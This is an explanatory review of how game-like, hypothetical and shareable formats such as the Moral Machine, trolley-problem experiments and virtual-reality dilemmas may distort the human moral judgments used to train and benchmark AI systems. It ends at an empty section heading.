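# Do playful, hypothetical and shareable formats change the moral judgments collected for AI?

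## What does it mean for a playful format to change a moral judgment?

People who build or study AI systems often want to know what humans think is right. They collect human judgments in value datasets, which they use to train, steer or test an AI system's moral or social behaviour. Many of these judgments come from light, quick activities, such as playing a web game about a moral dilemma, voting for the better of two chatbot replies, or tapping a thumbs-up button. Psychologists have run experiments that bear on whether such settings change people's answers.

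The same dilemma can be posed in two settings. One was the "Classic" mode of the Moral Machine, a website about the ethics of self-driving cars. A sepia cartoon showed an empty boxcar rolling towards five people, and a man in blue who could flip a switch to send it down a side track, where it would kill one person. The question "What should the man in blue do?" appeared above pictures of the two possible outcomes. After three scenarios, the player could share the link with friends. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 players. On average across countries, 81% said the man should flip the switch.

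The other setting is a laboratory. Bostyn's *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality* describes three volunteers sitting with electrodes on their wrists. Two of them will get a painful but safe electric shock unless the participant walks up to the third, looks them in the eyes and presses a button on their shoulder. The same participants had answered imaginary dilemmas two weeks earlier, and their answers only modestly predicted what they did in the laboratory.

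In both settings, acting means fewer people suffer. Almost everything else differs, so the cartoon is only one of many possible causes of a gap between the two sets of answers.

### Frames, stakes and three different questions

A frame is the way someone presents a question, separate from the options and outcomes in it. In a dilemma where a boxcar threatens five people, drawing the boxcar instead of describing it changes the frame, while replacing the five deaths with five lost meals changes the question. It is easy to change the question by accident when changing the frame. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, moved a runaway-train dilemma to a television game show, where pressing a button would save five contestants' winnings and cost a sixth contestant his. People thought it more right for a train passenger to intervene than for a passer-by,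 but on the show, with £200,000 at stake per contestant, they thought it less right for a fellow contestant to intervene than for an audience member. This reversal doesn't show that playing a game changes moral judgments, because the harm had changed from death to lost money, and the participants read about the show in ordinary prose without playing anything.

Gamification means adding features of games, such as cartoons, scores, levels or result screens, to a task that is not itself a game. It does not necessarily change the stakes. A hypothetical choice is one the person only imagines making, with no effect on anyone. A consequential choice is one the person believes will have a real effect on themselves or others. Roets, Bostyn and Sevenhant (2018), in *Of Mice, and Men, and Trolleys*, used sham shocks to mice, but the choice was still consequential for every participant who believed the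 shocks were real. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, doubt that all the participants believed this.

It also matters whether people judge if an act is right, predict whether they would do it, or actually do it. Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013), in *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, asked 240 students both "Is it acceptable to…?" and "Would you…?" about the same imaginary cases of sacrificing someone. On average, the probability of endorsing the sacrifice was 0.43 for the first wording and 0.51 for the second, so some students said they would do what they had called unacceptable. When the victim was a close relative, students were less likely to say they would make the sacrifice than to call it acceptable. The study did not test what students would do in a real situation.

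The opening contrast mixes these questions up, because Classic mode users were asked what a third person should do, while the laboratory recorded what participants did. Colman and colleagues object to the mouse experiment on similar grounds, because it compared pressing a button with predicting that one would press it, and participants weren't asked whether pressing was right. They add that moral judgments are worth studying even where behaviour departs from them. This matters for a value dataset because people sometimes do what they think is wrong. A choice with real consequences is therefore a better record of what people do when something depends on it, but not necessarily of their values.

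### The trolley problem and its two labels

The boxcar cartoon is a version of the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot proposed in 1967. In Foot's version, the driver decides what to do. Judith Jarvis Thomson later gave the decision to a passenger, and then to a bystander at a switch. She also introduced the footbridge case, where the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man in front of it. Players of the Classic mode were less willing to push (51%) than to switch (81%). Psychologists call these cases sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming fewer people would prevent harm to more.

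The utilitarian choice is the option that minimises total harm, and the deontological choice is the option that respects a rule against causing harm. Both words come from ethical theories, but here they describe only the options. People can pick either option for any reason, so their choice doesn't show that they hold the matching theory.

Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, give two reasons for this caution. First, people with strong psychopathic traits make more utilitarian choices than others. A likely explanation is that they care less about harming the one, since little else about psychopathy suggests special concern for the five. Second, the utilitarian option usually requires acting, while the deontological option requires doing nothing. If the large man were already falling off the footbridge and you could grab his arm, the deontological option would be to act. Someone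 who does nothing in both versions may simply dislike intervening.

Even in the plain switch case, many people's judgments are not strictly utilitarian. Sheskin and Baumard (2016), in *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*, found that 70% of one group called it morally acceptable to divert the trolley, but only 36% of another group called it morally required, as a strict utilitarian would. In a further study, 92% said it was required when the side track was empty, so people do accept a duty to divert the trolley when doing so harms no one. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, which covers the shock experiment with 794 participants, reports that many of their explanations were neither utilitarian nor deontological. These included concerns about fairness, a wish to avoid responsibility, and the belief that pain is easier to bear in company.

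Suppose presenting a dilemma as a cartoon raises the share of utilitarian choices. A developer would want to know whether players cared more about the five people, cared less about the one, or just felt freer to click on the option where something happens.

Researchers can vary a dilemma to find out why people's judgments differ. Gawronski and Ng review a model that uses four versions of each story. Acting does either more good than harm or more harm than good, and a moral norm either forbids or demands it. Comparing responses across the four versions separates sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms, and a general preference for doing nothing. Using this method, researchers found that people asked what they would do gave less weight to norms and were more reluctant to act than people asked what is acceptable. In a standard trolley case, the first effect makes people more likely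 to favor pulling the switch and the second makes them less likely to, so the effects can cancel out and a simple count of responses may show no difference.

### How an answer reaches an AI system

The most literal route is a vote. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, took about 18 million Moral Machine comparisons from 1.3 million people and built a research system in four steps:

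1. Each voter compares pairs of outcomes, for instance three passengers dying or two pedestrians.
2. A program learns from those comparisons how much weight the voter gives to features such as age or number of victims.
3. It combines the individual models into one model of the whole group.
4. When a new dilemma comes up, the system uses the group model to work out how the voters would rank the available options, and applies a voting rule to pick one.

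The voters never see the dilemma that the system finally decides. Their game answers stand in for them.

Chatbots mostly learn by another route. A person sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Many such picks train a preference model (engineers often say "reward model"), which predicts which output people will prefer. Developers then use its scores to train the chatbot, which shifts towards replies that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2025)* gives the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model. If replies A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

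$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. If 90% of people pick A, the fitted difference is about 2.2. If half of those same people instead click at random, A's share drops to 70% and the difference to about 0.85, though nobody's values have changed. A mild preference and a strong one mixed with careless clicking can therefore produce the same difference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)* describes such labels in general as judgments made under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity, not as ground truth. The size of a majority also doesn't measure moral weight. Noothigattu and colleagues remark that if people favour a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, it does not follow that the young patient's treatment is worth nine times as much to society.

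Product feedback comes with even less instruction, because nobody tells the user whether "good" means correct, kind or funny. The user taps thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a single reply, and the company stores the prompt, the reply and the tap. It can train a model to predict taps and use that as a preference model, or compare tap rates between two versions of a product.

Developers and researchers can also use human answers more directly. Developers can train a language model on people's decisions. In *Who Gets the Kidney? (2025)*, models trained on a small set of human choices between transplant patients moved towards the human pattern and began to express indecision, which they had never done before. Researchers can also use human answers as a benchmark. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) scored 75 model configurations by their distance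 from the average Moral Machine player and found that larger models came closer. Any effect the game had on its players' answers is part of that benchmark.

### What playful collection bundles together

"Playful" covers at least six ingredients, and a viral moral game usually has all of them at once.

- The game look: cartoons, scores, levels, a result screen at the end.
- Amusement. This can come apart from the look, since plain text can be funny and a cartoon can be grim.
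- Missing stakes. The choice is hypothetical, or has so little pivotality (the degree to which one person's answer determines the outcome) that it may as well be. One comparison among 18 million settles next to nothing, even if an engineer does use it.
- An audience, real or imagined. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane, in *Moral Dilemmas*, cite evidence that people reject sacrifice more often when told that others are observing them.
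- Haste, because the next screen is waiting.
- Self-selected players. About 20,000 Classic mode users filled in an optional survey; 75% of them were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had a college education.

Unlike the others, the last item concerns who answers, and it would skew the totals even if the format did not affect any individual player.

We can learn little about the other ingredients from an experiment on one, and their effects may be opposite. If an audience makes people more cautious about sacrifice and a cartoon makes them less cautious, a shareable cartoon could show no net effect even though both features change people's judgments. The laboratory shock experiment does not isolate the effect of the stakes either. It made the harm real, but it also put the potential victims in the room, watching, and used recruited participants instead of internet volunteers.

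### Three ways a frame can matter

Most reports of a format effect describe a level shift, which is a change in the share of people who choose an option. A format can also weaken predictive validity, which is how well a person's answer in one setting predicts the same person's choice in another. A hypothetical example with ten people shows that these effects are separate. Each person faces a trolley-style choice with real stakes, and answers the same dilemma in a plain survey and in two different games.

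| Person | Real stakes | Plain survey | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | divert | divert | divert | divert |
| 2 | divert | divert | divert | divert |
| 3 | divert | divert | divert | leave |
| 4 | divert | divert | divert | leave |
| 5 | divert | leave | divert | leave |
| 6 | leave | leave | divert | divert |
| 7 | leave | leave | leave | divert |
| 8 | leave | leave | leave | leave |
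| 9 | leave | leave | leave | leave |
| 10 | leave | leave | leave | leave |
| **Number who divert** | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| **Answers that match the real choice** | – | 9 | 9 | 5 |

Game A raises the share of people who divert from 40% in the survey to 60%, yet it predicts their real choices as well as the survey does. Both are wrong about one person in ten. Game B leaves the share at 40%, so a researcher comparing totals would report that the format had no effect. But its answers no longer help predict who will divert for real, because half of those who divert in the game divert for real, and so do half of those who don't.

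Which failure is worse depends on how the judgments will be used. Game B is at least as suitable as the survey for a collector who needs only the overall split, but it is unsuitable for one who wants to model individuals, as in the second step of the voting system. Both failures can occur in the same real experiment. Roets and colleagues found that imaginary dilemmas drew more deontological answers than the mouse choice did, and that those answers did not predict the mouse choice. But in Dickinson's *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026), answers to imaginary trolley cases helped to predict choices made four to five years later about other people's real bonus payments.

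The remaining possibility is that a frame makes answers more inconsistent, which one round of questions cannot reveal. Suppose the ten people play Game B again, and this time persons 3, 4, 8 and 9 divert. The share is still 40%, but eight people have changed their answers. If the same four had diverted both times, the game would be measuring something stable about them, though not what they do under real stakes. Some inconsistency is normal in serious surveys too. Gawronski and Ng report that when American online workers repeated the four-version dilemmas after a month, their sensitivity to consequences correlated at 0.81 with the earlier measurement, but their preference for inaction correlated at only 0.41.

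Inconsistent answers can also look like a level shift, because random clicks move any lopsided result towards an even split. Inconsistency can also disrupt the collection itself, since some collectors save effort by choosing each new question based on the person's earlier answers. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated this method with artificial respondents. It worked despite a little noise, but when a respondent's preferences changed drastically partway through and the cases had many features, it did no better than asking questions at random, and sometimes worse.

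## What did the Moral Machine measure, and how much came from its format?

The boxcar cartoon was a minor part of the Moral Machine website. In the main activity, Judge mode, players chose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes would kill. Between June 2016 and December 2017, players in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million of these decisions. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) presented the results as evidence of what the public expects from machines. AI researchers still use them as a standard of human values, so it matters how much the game's format influenced them.

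### What players saw

Each screen showed two cartoon pictures under the question "What should the self-driving car do?" In one picture the car stayed on course, in the other it swerved, and skull icons marked who would die. The player clicked on the outcome they judged better, watched a short animation meant to clear the mind, and moved on to the next scenario. The screen showed only pictures unless the player clicked a button to open a written description.

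A session had 13 crashes. Twelve tested six contrasts, with two crashes for each: humans against pets, more people against fewer, young against old, fit against large, high status against low, and women against men. The other crash was entirely random. In every crash, the software also randomised which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. That gave about 26 million possible dilemmas. Some of the 20 characters, such as criminals and doctors, were included mainly to make the crashes less repetitive.

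At the end, players saw a results page showing which character they had spared most and which they had sacrificed most. It also compared the weight they gave each of nine features with other players' average. Players could share the page with their friends. The site also invited them to fill in a survey about themselves.

In the interview *Engaging people in this discussion will increase trust*, Edmond Awad, one of the Moral Machine's developers, says that the team made some design choices that were "not ideal for a scientific experiment" but helped them reach more people. For example, they asked few questions about the players and kept text to a minimum. The site eventually collected about 100 million decisions from eight million people.

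### From clicks to preferences

Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, a survey method for working out how much each feature of an option matters when many features vary at once. Take age. Because the software assigned the other features at random, the young groups were as likely as the old ones to be standing in the car's path. Over millions of crashes such differences even out, and what remains is the effect of age:

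$$\Delta P = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{old})$$

This quantity, called the average marginal component effect, was 0.49 for age. The crashes that tested age always set a younger group against an older one, so the two groups' probabilities of being spared add up to one, and 0.49 means that players spared the younger group roughly 75% of the time. The effect for staying on course over swerving was only 0.06, which means that players chose to stay on course about 53% of the time.

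The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Players also tended to spare people who were crossing legally, and they showed weaker preferences for women, fit people and people of high status. Compared with an adult alone, a girl alone had a 15 percentage point higher chance of being spared, and a cat had a 16 percentage point lower chance. Players spared criminals less often than dogs. The strength of these preferences varied by country. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Indonesia, and stronger in a group that included most of Latin America.

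The sizes of these effects depend on which crashes the game contained. According to the supplement to *The Moral Machine Experiment*, the designers later added a few crashes between similar groups, such as men against men, but left them out of the main results. They expected that giving such crashes equal weight would halve the effects of five features, including age and gender, and increase the effects of legality and of staying on course. This makes sense, because a player choosing between two old groups has to go by something other than age. So 0.49 is the influence of age in dilemmas built to make age matter, not a measure of how much people care about age in general.

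Awad and colleagues checked several features of the format. The effects were similar in the first crash and the thirteenth, on the left and right of the screen, and on phones and desktop computers. The effects also kept the same direction and order when the researchers used only each player's first completed session. Those players had not yet seen a results page, so comparing themselves with others can't have produced the main preferences. But players may have anticipated the page, since anyone who arrived through a friend's shared result knew the game would produce one for them too.

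Another check compared players who had opened a written description with those who had relied on the pictures. The readers showed larger effects, which suggests that hard-to-read icons did not inflate the results. But players chose whether to read the description, and those who did may already have had clearer preferences.

### Who played

The site had 2.3 million users in this period, all self-selected. About 586,000 gave demographic information. Like the Classic mode players, they were mostly young, college-educated men, and 27% were female.

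To see whether this mattered, the researchers reweighted the American players who had answered the survey so that they matched the US population in gender, age, income and education. An older woman's answers then counted for more and a young man's for less. The effects kept their direction and order, apart from the small preference for pedestrians over passengers. Having too many men would also distort the results little if men and women gave nearly the same answers. When the researchers split the players by gender, age, education, income, politics and religion, no subgroup reversed any of the nine preferences.

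Reweighting can correct for the imbalances that the survey recorded, but not for people's choice to play. It gives more weight to the older women who played, who may differ from the older women who found the idea distasteful and closed the page. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is self-selected and that policymakers shouldn't treat the data as the final word. They add that their players probably resemble the people most likely to buy a driverless car early. That is a fair point about the car market, but it doesn't extend to value datasets in general.

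Some evidence suggests that players' choices were not random. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, according to the World Values Survey, the more its players' choices differed from those of American players (a correlation of 0.49). Random clicking would not produce that pattern, but a distortion common to all players would leave it intact. If the cartoons made players everywhere a bit more ready to sacrifice the old, countries would still rank in the same order by their difference from the United States.

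### The missing third answer

A player who believed that a car should ignore gender had no way to say so. The designers forced a choice because they wanted players to face hard decisions. As a result, a player who thinks gender is irrelevant but leans towards saving the woman when made to choose gives the same answer as one who thinks cars should be programmed to save women.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how people's answers changed when they could choose to treat both sides equally. They analysed answers from 2,352 people who passed attention checks, drawn from US and UK samples that roughly matched each country's population. They randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of a survey. One group had to choose between, for example, killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The other group could also choose to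 treat men and women equally. In the first group, 87.7% chose to save women, while in the second, 97.9% chose equal treatment. Equal treatment was also the most popular answer for every other feature except the number of lives, where people still wanted the car to save more.

The third option did not mention killing, so people may have found it more pleasant. In a study with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded it to say that the car would decide who to save and who to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), though 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. A last group of 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, while the other also considered age, gender and status. Most people (89.9%)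 chose the first car.

Bigman and Gray also ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants self-driving cars to favor one race.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, defend the game by arguing that players who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored it too, by deciding every crash on some other feature. If millions had done so, they add, the effect of age would have vanished. This is true, but devising such a policy and sticking to it through 13 crashes is a lot to expect of players. Results from the forced group in Bigman and Gray's experiment suggest that people don't do this spontaneously.

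They also argue that the third option has its own framing problem, because the same policy sounds good when described as "treat equally" and awful when described as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people." They note that Bigman and Gray's more neutral rewording reduced the equality answers by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

The reply also reports data that the original paper had left out. After a session, players could set a slider for each feature, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the midpoint was the most common setting for gender and fitness, but not for age, number of lives, species or legality. Status was the exception, since players had favoured high-status people in the crashes but mostly asked for equal treatment on the sliders.

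The slider responses are weaker evidence than the huge sample suggests. Each slider started at an estimate of the player's own preference, based on the crashes they had just judged, and people tend to stay near a starting point. Looking only at people who moved a given slider helps, but they also started from that estimate. The scale also didn't label its midpoint as equal treatment. The two sides mainly disagree about age. They agree that most people, when given the option, want cars to ignore gender, fitness and status.

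A later experiment by Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, helps to explain the dispute. They point out that "equally" doesn't specify what a car should do, since a car that ignores gender still has to hit somebody. So they gave 102 people a third option that named a rule: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Staying on course was chosen over either victim by 76%, compared with 67% for choosing at random and 61% for alternating. The table compares the three ways of wording the impartial option.

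| Wording of the third option | Chose it for gender | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both equally (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Ignore personal features (Bigman and Gray, second study) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a named rule (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

The samples differ, and the last one is small, so the exact drops are uncertain, but the contrast between the columns is large. People want gender ignored however the question is worded. For age, a large majority supports a vague promise of equality, but there is no such majority for a rule that might mean running over the child. So players' preference for sparing the young is more than an artefact of forced choice, whereas their preference for sparing women mostly looks like a tie-break.

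### Is a game the wrong instrument?

Other critics object to the whole exercise. Awad says in the interview that many people thought a game was the wrong way to involve the public because internet users are too biased and uninformed. Paulo and colleagues list John Harris's *The Immoral Machine* (2020) among works that question whether ordinary people's preferences should have any influence on how cars are programmed.

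Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, agree that experts should write the rules. They argue that experts still need to know what the public thinks, either to break a tie or to prepare for a backlash. Their example is Germany, where an official ethics commission ruled out any distinction based on age. A regulator who follows the commission should expect public anger if a car kills a child to spare a pensioner. Even rough results from the Moral Machine can be useful for this purpose, since anticipating anger requires knowing people's gut reactions as well as their considered views.

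Some critics object that such crashes almost never happen. The reply is that cars distribute smaller risks all the time. When a car passes between a truck and a cyclist, giving one more room means giving the other less. Suppose that ordinary cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. Driverless cars would kill 15 passengers and five cyclists under one program, and one passenger and 19 cyclists under another. Which program is better is a real question, but players of the Moral Machine never answered it. They judged crashes in which every death was certain, and Awad and colleagues say that such answers are only a starting point for studying the statistical version.

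They also face the objection that what people say in a survey is a poor guide to what they do. They reply that drivers' behaviour is irrelevant, because a driver in a crash has a fraction of a second and acts on reflex, whereas engineers can program a car in advance to do what people think is best "from the comfort of an armchair".

This argument is convincing about behaviour, but it is a weaker defence of the game. Armchair judgments have the advantage that people have time to think, but the Moral Machine did little to encourage thinking. Although players could take as long as they liked (the analysis kept any answer that took up to 30 minutes), the site gave them hardly any text, no arguments to consider and another crash scenario after every click. Even if armchair judgments should guide machines, these may not have been the right ones to collect.

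### What the votes became

A forced choice can become a rule in a voting system like that of Noothigattu and colleagues, which uses a model of the players to decide new dilemmas. Suppose someone trained a similar system on answers like those of Bigman and Gray's forced-choice group, where 87.7% favoured saving women. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that share corresponds to a score difference of about 2.0 in favour of women. With everything else equal, the system would spare the woman every time, although nearly everyone who had the option asked for gender to be ignored. More voters or a better voting rule wouldn't change this, because the forced choice left that option out.

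More recent projects mainly use the data to test language models. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) compared the answers of 19 models in over 100 languages with the human answers and found that most models did not agree strongly with them. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trained agents to follow different norms and compared their choices with the players' combined answers. In early tests the models often refused to answer because of their safety training. Refusing may be a reasonable response to whether a machine should rank lives, but a set of two-way choices has no option for it, or for treating people equally.

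Takemoto calculated the nine effects for each model, just as for human players, and used the distance between the two sets of numbers to measure how far the model was from the average player. A tenfold increase in model size reduced this distance by about 21%, which Takemoto calls better alignment with human moral preferences. For social status, at least, a smaller distance means a closer match to a bias that players rejected. On the sliders they indicated that status should carry no weight, but in the crashes they favoured executives over homeless people, so a model that ignores status gets a worse score.

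Researchers also use the data as a target for steering models towards the values of particular countries. Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, ask a model to answer each dilemma as four personas from a country, based on the World Values Survey. Three personas represent age groups and one represents the country as a whole. The method then shifts the model's answer towards the average of the four, and makes further adjustments only when these look reliable. Across 20 countries, this brought six of seven models 10 to 24% closer to the local Moral Machine results, and the seventh 3% closer.

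The human answers are used only for scoring, not for steering. This avoids training a model on the game's distortions, but the score still includes them. If people in some country answer a conventional survey one way and play the game another way, a model that matched the survey perfectly would score lower for it. Still, a conventional survey does help to predict the game's results, which is mildly reassuring about the game.

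### The missing plain version

None of this shows how the playfulness affected people's judgments. The researchers randomised nearly everything in the crash scenarios, but they did not randomly assign some visitors to a version that wasn't a game. Every player in the dataset got the cartoons and could expect a results page, so the checks on devices, screen positions and first sessions only compare one part of the game with another.

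The forced group in Bigman and Gray's experiment comes closer to a plain version of the Moral Machine. These people were recruited for a survey and answered direct questions about policy, and their preferences ran in the same direction as the players'. So the cartoons probably didn't create the preferences, though it is harder to tell whether they changed their strength. In the survey, 87.7% favored saving women and 12.3% favored saving men. That 75-point gap is far larger than the game's 49-point gap for age, even though saving women was one of the weak preferences in the game. Playfulness might have weakened that preference, but a simpler explanation is that a direct question about gender gives people nothing else to consider, while a crash scenario also includes traffic lights and a choice of lanes. The participants were different too.

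Awad and colleagues cite a study by Sütfeld and colleagues, which compared virtual reality with written surveys, as a sign that the Moral Machine results hold for other ways of presenting the dilemmas. They add that more work is needed. Virtual reality makes a crash more vivid, but doesn't necessarily make it more or less like a game.

A direct test would randomly assign visitors to either the game or a plain-text version of the same 13 crashes, with no results page and nothing to share. It would then compare the nine effects across the two versions and count how many people finish each one.

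## Does presenting a moral question as a game or a joke change the answer?

The Moral Machine never had a plain version to compare it with, but *Tracing Tomorrow*, a smaller online game for British teenagers, did. *Testing Design Bioethics Methods* (Lyreskog, Pavarini and colleagues, 2022) compared the game with a survey that posed the same dilemmas about software that uses a young person's online activity to predict their risk of mental illness. Participants decided, for example, whether to tell their parents or friends about a risk assessment. The survey had equivalent questions and answers in the same order, but it had less detail and no continuous story.

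The researchers recruited 16- to 18-year-olds, randomly assigned them to the game or the survey, and analysed the responses of 103 players and 198 survey-takers. Everyone rated the activity against surveys they had taken before. Players felt more present in the story's world than survey-takers did (by about 0.9 standard deviations) and enjoyed themselves more (by about 0.7). They also reported losing track of time more, and one said it "felt like I was scrolling through Instagram". The two groups did not differ significantly on four statements about authenticity, such as "The choices I made in the survey represent my own values".

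The paper compares participants' experiences, not their moral choices. Players may have been more or less willing than survey-takers to tell their parents and still have felt equally authentic. A sincere answer can also be a poor guide to what the person would do, as in the laboratory shock experiment. Lyreskog and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They asked about authenticity to find out how common role-playing was, not to establish whether the answers were authentic. They also planned the sample to detect differences of about 0.4 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed a smaller loss of authenticity.

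The two groups also lost participants at different rates. Of the 554 people who started, many of those assigned to the game never came back to finish the questionnaire, because they had to open the game in a new browser tab and then return to the old one. If the software split the 554 evenly, about 37% of the players and 71% of the survey-takers remained. The players who remained may have been unusually patient or have liked the game more than those who left.

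The participants also didn't know that they were in a study of a game. The researchers called it a "graphical journey" because they worried that the word "game" would bias the results. So the experiment can't show what effect the word has, although the precaution suggests that people who design such studies expect it to have one.

### Playing as yourself

People may play a part in a moral game. Someone who robs a stranger in a game may be trying out the role of a thief, and in that case a dataset that records the robbery as that person's moral judgment is wrong. *Tracing Tomorrow* asked players to play as themselves and gave them no on-screen character, but Lyreskog and colleagues say it is unclear whether these cues are necessary or sufficient to prevent role-playing. Their result therefore gives little reason to think that people answer as themselves in games that give the player a name,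 a face and a backstory.

Research on commercial video games is mixed. *It's a Terrible Choice to Make but Also a Necessary One* (Wright and Denisova, 2024) reviews studies in which players often relied on their own morals and hesitated when a game told them to do something immoral. Players of *Detroit: Become Human*, a game about androids, largely kept to their moral codes even with a timer running. But the review also covers the theory of moral disengagement, according to which people can set aside their usual standards and do things in a game that they wouldn't do in life. Designers can encourage this by making the victims seem less human.

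Both accounts can be true of the same player, who may hesitate because the act feels wrong and then do it anyway because it's only a game. A dataset that stores only the final click omits the hesitation, which was the better evidence of what the player thought was right.

Some researchers see role-playing as a benefit. De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025), in *Beyond Value Elicitation*, used a guided role-playing game to learn about the values of people who use digital systems. Participants acted as themselves in a realistic setting and explained their choices as the story went on. A language model then turned the record of each person's game into a written moral profile. To check the profiles, the researchers had the model use them to predict participants' answers to a questionnaire about new dilemmas.

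This is a more demanding check than asking players if they felt authentic, because it compares their behavior in the game with what they said outside it. But it is a proof of concept with no comparison to another method, so an ordinary interview might have produced profiles that predicted the questionnaire answers just as well or better.

### When the game keeps score

Games also give players feedback. In *The Great Fire*, a game set in 1940s Australia, the player is a cinema usher confronted by a murderous psychopath. A "morality meter" at the top of the screen adds up how good or evil the player's choices have been. *The effect of morality meters on ethical decision making in video games* (Ryan, McEwan and colleagues, 2023) compared three versions of the meter with no meter.

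Players mostly ignored the meter when the right choice was obvious. The researchers suspected that some players would rob a homeless person in one scene if the meter rated it as good, but Neuroscience News' *Gaming Our Morality* reports that this didn't happen. The meter did influence morally ambiguous choices, and it had more influence when its other ratings broadly matched what players already believed than when it rated obvious wrongs as good.

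The effect on ambiguous choices is a problem for value datasets. Nobody needs a million volunteers to find out whether it's wrong to rob the homeless. Collectors want human judgments most where the answer is unclear, and that is where players were most open to the game's suggestions. (What other people's approval does is a separate matter, since the meter gave only the designers' verdict.)

Malcolm Ryan, who led the work, adds that about 10% of players will steal from the homeless person whatever the meter shows. Because they steal even without a reward, it doesn't follow that they will do anything to win, as the press account puts it. They might be acting a part, or curious about what happens next. In a serious survey, a few respondents might give the same answer and mean it. The experiment can't distinguish between these people, because all four versions were games. It isolates the effect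 of the meter but doesn't show what would change if the same story were a page of text.

### Standing on the footbridge

Much larger differences appeared when researchers put people inside a dilemma. In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) built the footbridge case with software for making video games. Participants wore a headset and stood on a virtual bridge behind a large man, while a trolley rolled towards five people on the track below. A voice told them they could push the man, and they had ten seconds to do so with a joystick. A second group read the dilemma on a screen, along with nine other dilemmas, and answered whether pushing was morally acceptable and whether they would do it.

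The researchers ran the experiment first with 40 people from a university participant pool and then with 60 members of the public. Half of each sample got the virtual version.

| Sample | Called pushing acceptable (text) | Said they would push (text) | Pushed (virtual reality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University, 40 people | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Public, 60 people | 10% | 10% | 63% |

These groups are small (70% is 14 people), but the gap is very large and appeared twice. The difference between judging an act and doing it doesn't explain the gap, because the readers who said what they would do were no more likely to say they would push than to call pushing acceptable.

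Francis and colleagues looked for signs that people pushed because it felt like a video game. They gave text dilemmas to another 40 people, half of whom answered by pushing a joystick forward, and the joystick made no significant difference. In the virtual version, people who often played video games were not significantly more likely to push. With 20 or 30 people, this second check could detect only a strong relationship, and it wouldn't reveal whether gamers and non-gamers alike treated the simulation as a game.

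Participants' heart rates suggest that they didn't treat the virtual dilemma purely as a game. In both samples, heart rates rose by about five beats per minute during the dilemma but fell when participants pushed an ordinary virtual object. However, the second reading in the dilemma came after the trolley had hit somebody, so the rise may reflect the sight of the crash more than the decision.

The wording was also flawed. The text stated that the stranger would die and the five would live, but the voice in the headset told participants to push the large person "if you want to save the people" and never mentioned that he would die. Francis and colleagues reply that the virtual scene makes his death obvious. That seems fair, but a voice that suggests pushing and mentions only the benefit still nudges people to push. In the second sample, the virtual group also happened to score higher on a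 test of psychopathic traits, which tend to go with utilitarian choices. This probably matters less, since the two groups in the first sample had the same average score on the main scale and the gap was just as wide.

Francis and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who read the dilemma mostly think about the act of pushing, while people who see the five people on the track give more weight to what will happen to them. They mention two earlier virtual reality studies of the switch case. In one, most people made the utilitarian choice whether they acted in the simulation or just gave a judgment. In the other, utilitarian choices were more common in the simulation. So immersion may raise the share of utilitarian choices, by an amount that depends on the case.

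### Immersed, amused or told that it's a game

Immersion and amusement are different, though a good game usually provides both. An immersed player pays attention to the people in the story almost as if they were there, while an amused player keeps some distance from them. Each can occur without the other, immersion in a horror film and amusement in a one-line joke. Calling something a game is a third factor, because the label can affect people's expectations before they've seen anything.

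Immersion and playfulness can therefore have opposite effects on how seriously a person takes the question, but they may still produce the same answer. In the footbridge dilemma, one person may push the fat man because the five people on the track suddenly seem real, and another because his fall looks silly and his death doesn't register. Both make the utilitarian choice, but the first has thought harder about the victims than a survey-taker would, and the second has hardly thought about them. A researcher who sees only that more people pushed can't tell whether the format made the answers better or worse.

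### What a single word can do

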